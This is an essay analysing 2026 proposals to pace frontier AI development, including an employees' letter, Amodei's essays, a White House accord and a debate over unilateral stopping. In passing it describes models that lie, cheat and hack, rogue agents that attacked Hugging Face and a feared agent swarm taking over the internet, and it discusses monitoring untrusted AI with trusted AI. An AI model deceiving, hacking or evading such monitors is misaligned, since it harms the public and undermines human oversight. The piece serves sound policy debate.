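No government is close to signing MIRI's treaty, but in 2026 many of the people who build frontier AI began asking for a way to slow it down. Employees of the leading companies published an open letter in July. Dario Amodei followed with essays in September and November, and between the two, President Trump and six technology companies signed a safety accord. None of these texts would halt AI development, and the accord doesn't even commit anyone to slow down.

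### The employees' letter

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures from staff at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total later passed 1,300. Willison lists Amodei, Jack Clark, Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever among the names. The signatories wanted the option to buy time to deal with new risks, and thought nobody yet had the technical or political means to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means.

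In their open letter, frontier lab employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, endorsed the letter as a request to prepare for later coordination.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma. If that is right, the signatories were sensible to ask for the tools first, because a promise to slow down is worth little until rivals can check that it is being kept.

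Their request still lacks detail when judged by the six questions. It names the US government as the actor, but "support" could mean anything from a speech to a large research budget, and there is no threshold, deadline or penalty. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague. An official who wanted to act on the request could find details in the 2025 report by Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, which describes verification technologies that nobody has finished building. A government could fund an agency to test them by a set date.

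### What Anthropic could do alone

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. He was also alarmed by the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

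Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available at the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do lie, cheat and hack, so he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. This explains how the extra time would be used better than the 2023 letter did, but it still depends on his expectation that the research would succeed.

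Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier company would admit a permanent team of outside evaluators, such as METR, with access like an employee's. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff. They could publish their conclusions, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked. Amodei's model is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

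Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. It could do so without losing its lead, because evaluators only take up some staff time and create some risk of leaks. Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. The arrangement resembles the continuous monitoring inside companies that Brundage thought an AI inspectorate would need. But a company that invites evaluators can presumably remove them, whereas IAEA inspectors enter under a treaty.

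Anthropic's evaluators had started work by the end of November. However, Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given them an employee's full access, because the companies have trade secrets to protect and the access is expensive and annoying to provide.

### What needs rivals to agree

No company can take the second or third step alone. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. In the third, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

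Agreeing on standards is the easier half of the second step. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic was already working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for grading attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A limit on speed is harder to agree on, because each company could lose ground to its rivals. It may also be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, so Amodei wants the US government to grant an exemption. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

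The other company heads also meant different things by their support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who endorsed the essay, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but, like other controls on releases, would not cover models that companies use internally.

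Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition is pushing companies towards the worst outcomes but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its head, Dario Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. The leading company does gain from a rule that preserves its lead. This is a good reason to want public officials to set the limit, but it does not show that the limit is a bad idea. Amodei had himself called on governments to require the first step of every frontier company.

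### A speed limit like SALT

Infobae reports that Amodei compared a possible international "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and thought such a limit barely achievable. This comparison is more useful than his remark about selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, because SALT limited states that already had nuclear weapons and still distrusted each other.

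The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side. It worked without inspectors, because satellites could count missile silos and submarines, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. It did not limit warheads, so both countries fitted several to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing within the rules.

A speed limit on AI would be hard to verify by satellite, which can find a data centre but cannot show which model is writing the code inside it. If governments limited only what they could count, such as the size of training runs, developers would have a reason to put more effort into algorithms, much as the superpowers put more effort into warheads under SALT. The two governments would need people or devices inside each other's laboratories, which is more intrusive than anything SALT's negotiators had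 to ask for, and neither government has agreed to it.

The balance of power was also different in 1972. The Soviet Union had caught up with the United States by then, so a freeze did not lock it into an inferior position. Amodei wants China to stay behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he would not let a slowdown help China overtake, and that he backs tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against "distillation", which is training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one.

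Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from governing AI. The newspaper has its own motives, but its complaint resembles the Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

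The two governments did agree on a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, praises the White House for taking steps in September to set one up with China. A hotline would not limit AI development, but it could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before the first SALT agreement. At the same pace, a limit on the speed of AI development would come in 2035.

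### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** that monitor models during training and use, for example to stop them from hacking.
- **An internal team** that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
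- **An outside auditor** who assesses the controls independently.
- **A committee of the company's board** that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time".

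Its most important gap is that it does not define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, limit the audit to the parts that work and publish a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would profit from stricter rules, but the gap is real. Nuclear safeguards avoid this problem because governments pay the IAEA and plant operators cannot choose their inspectors.

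The accord answers the first two questions more clearly than the employees' letter. Anyone can check whether each of the six companies has appointed a board committee, but not much else, and a company that ignored the accord would suffer only embarrassment. States have gone further than the federal government in some respects. Illinois now requires safety audits, and new laws in California create a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which has provisions on risk management and independent evaluation.

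A few days after the signing, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is due around the start of February 2027.

### A wait before the next model

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, is more specific than his first. He still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants a law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles:

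1. Companies must assess risks when they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
2. A government agency or approved third party must test and audit the models, and officials may block training, internal use or release.
3. Companies must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company must wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait.
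5. Models that reach a given level of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security, or officials may halt their training or deployment.

States could set stricter rules in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

The waiting period is the most original of these proposals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compared it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A control rod absorbs neutrons, so each generation of fissions produces a smaller next one. A waiting period, however, increases the time between generations of AI without reducing how much each one improves.

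Amodei's scheme more closely matches another feature of reactors, their reliance on delayed neutrons. Almost all the neutrons in a chain reaction appear at the instant of fission. If those were the only ones, a new generation would follow about every ten-thousandth of a second, far too fast for anyone to control. Slightly less than 1% appear seconds later, which raises the average interval to about a tenth of a second and gives operators time to move the control rods. In Amodei's scheme, the wait corresponds to the delayed neutrons, and the regulator's power to extend the wait or block the training corresponds to the rods.

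To see how much difference the delay could make, suppose that a company's next model takes six months to build, and that each model helps to build its successor in half the time. The next six models would take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and the sixth would arrive less than a week after the fifth. If the company had to wait after each of the first five, and made no progress while it waited, the total time for all six would be as follows.

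| Wait after each model | Time until the sixth successor |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| 14 days | 14 months |
| 60 days | 22 months |
| 90 days | 27 months |

The figures are invented and exaggerate the effect, since researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. Even so, they would have at least two months to study each new model instead of a few days.

Other countries would not have to wait. Amodei believes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait shortened the lead by 90 days, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations of models and a twelve-month lead after four. Amodei proposes to keep restricting China's supply of chips so that it cannot catch up so quickly. The pace he proposes for America therefore depends on how well the export controls work.

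Mowshowitz doubts the first two principles more than the fourth. He thinks a company could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little, and says Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to comply with a California statute and a separate policy that it actually follows. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects in a quote published by Freedom Bunker that Amodei devotes pages to making AI trustworthy and none to the officials who would hold the switch. Dwarkesh Patel's fear that a hostile administration could misuse vague powers also applies here, although a rule that specifies a number of days is harder to misuse than one that prohibits "autonomy risk".

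| Question | Employees' letter | Amodei, September | White House Accord | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The US government | Frontier companies, then governments | Six companies | Companies at or near the frontier |
| What must they do? | Support work on tools for slowing down | Admit evaluators, then agree on limits | Set up controls, audits and board oversight | Assess risks, admit evaluators and wait between generations |
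| At what threshold? | No answer | No answer | No answer | A large gain in capability, not yet defined |
| How does anyone check? | The tools would have to provide this | Embedded evaluators | An outside auditor of unspecified qualifications | Evaluators and approved auditors |
| What follows a breach? | No answer | No answer | Nothing in law | Officials could block training or release |
| What if others refuse? | No answer | Chip controls against China | No answer | Chip controls against China |

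The missing threshold in the last column matters most for the wait, which a developer could avoid by salami slicing.

### What companies and officials have stopped

In 2026, both companies and officials stopped parts of AI development, although people who dismiss every plan to slow AI often say that nobody can stop it.

In the clearest case, the US government required Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. Fortune reports that the models stayed suspended for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full launch and release the model in restricted tiers. The government could act because none of these models was open-weight, and it needed no new treaty or AI law.

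The companies also slowed development voluntarily. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month, with large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity.

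Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. It moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. It paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse more reliably. It is also trying out its own version of the waiting period. For 14 days, it may use a model that advances the frontier for safety research, but not to make later models more capable. This wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

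Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened. Nobody else saw the original date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. But the blog notes that the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its October share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk, and accepts that there probably was some delay. Anthropic also released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so the delay cost it little in sales that quarter.

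The delay may still have reduced Anthropic's lead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Most of Anthropic's measures were not yet public, so these launches are weak evidence of whether Google will copy them, but no rival had matched the delay when Amodei announced it.

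In 2026, a government switched off two of the leading American models, and companies postponed training that they expected to be profitable, so the claim that nothing can be stopped is wrong about those models. These events don't show that rivals can be held to a shared, lasting limit. Each company chose when to end its own pause. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so Anthropic's customers got their access back without anyone having shown that the next model would be safe to build. China was not party to the pauses or the government's action.

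### Stopping without the others

People who agree that superintelligence could kill everyone disagree about whether a careful company should stop even if others continue. Scott Alexander argues against it in "Against SURA", using an abbreviation he coined for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz, in a long reply, quotes Alexander's definition of SURA as the view that a company that takes the danger seriously should stop even if the race will continue without it, its worried employees should resign whatever their jobs, and a worried country should restrict AI even if others do not.

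Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, a label from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. He thinks it probably won't happen. Humanity would then have to rely on Plan C, his name for everything else, in which companies race and the most careful of them try to make their systems safe in time. Plan C would go worse if the careful people had all resigned, so he would campaign for the pause while keeping them in the laboratories.

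Suppose a global pause has a chance *a* of happening, and that humanity survives with probability *S*<sub>A</sub> if it does and *S*<sub>C</sub> if it does not. A wave of resignations raises *a* by *g* but lowers *S*<sub>C</sub> by *d*. The resignations help if

*g*(*S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>C</sub>) > (1 − *a* − *g*)*d*.

Suppose *a* is 10%, *S*<sub>A</sub> is 95% and *g* is one percentage point. Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%, which would make *S*<sub>C</sub> about 73%. The resignations are worthwhile only if they lower *S*<sub>C</sub> by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who thinks *S*<sub>C</sub> is only 10% would find them worthwhile even if they lowered it by almost a full point. People who agree on the effects of quitting can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether it is worthwhile, because they disagree about how likely the laboratories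 are to succeed.

Alexander told Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, that a really good version of Plan C would have a better than 90% chance of working. He started from his overall risk estimate of 25% and reasoned that a well-run effort should have a little less than half that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this sort of personal judgement. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve the problem with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

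Mowshowitz grants that Plan C might work and calls this uncertainty Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks Alexander treats a question of degree as all or nothing. Plan C would suffer badly if every careful person left every laboratory, but one more resignation might help both plans by drawing public attention and putting pressure on the company. He also denies that most people worried about AI want a unilateral stop with no fallback.

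Mowshowitz also objects on moral grounds that someone who helps build a thing that might kill everyone cannot excuse this by saying that somebody else would build it otherwise. No estimate of *S*<sub>C</sub> settles this objection, though he allows that a person might weigh the costs and benefits and help build it anyway.

Amodei defends staying in the race by arguing that a leading company can make its rivals more careful. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Events in 2026 partly support his theory. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators as soon as Anthropic did, which suggests that easy precautions spread. There is no such example yet for a harder one, such as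 delaying training.

Before November, Anthropic's position on slowing down depended on its rivals. Tech Trenches says Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every competitor did the same, and calls it a pledge the company would never have to keep. That is a little harsh, because if every company made such a pledge and could check the others, all of them would have to slow down. Without a way to check, each could wait forever for the others.

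### The laboratories' own plan

Critics ask those who fear extinction from AI for a workable plan. Mowshowitz asks the same of the companies building superintelligence, and says their plan is "No Plan". He says most of their leaders know that the public does not want AI systems to take charge, an outcome he calls "handoverism", but offer only vague talk of democratic control and the hope that wiser AI systems will help work it out.

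Amodei rejects the suggestion that he wants humans to hand over power. He says that he has argued for democratic government of AI throughout his essays, and that letting AI govern would be a terrible idea. Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision. In these statements, neither Amodei nor Anthropic explains how people would keep control of a system that was better than they were at almost everything.

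Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has described a more concrete approach, in which developers would use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep the untrustworthy ones too weak to endanger the world. He thinks this would fail at the current rate of progress and would require a cap on that rate. But he does not know a good way to set or enforce a cap, so he makes the same request as the employees' letter.

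Mowshowitz concludes that every alternative to handing over control is worse, except not building superintelligence, and he would like someone to find a better option. His preference leaves open the same questions as MIRI's treaty. In the meantime, a government could start to gauge the urgency with a proposal from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Apollo wants developers to report how much of the work of building new models they have already automated. A legislature could name the companies, set a quarterly deadline and let the embedded evaluators check the figures.
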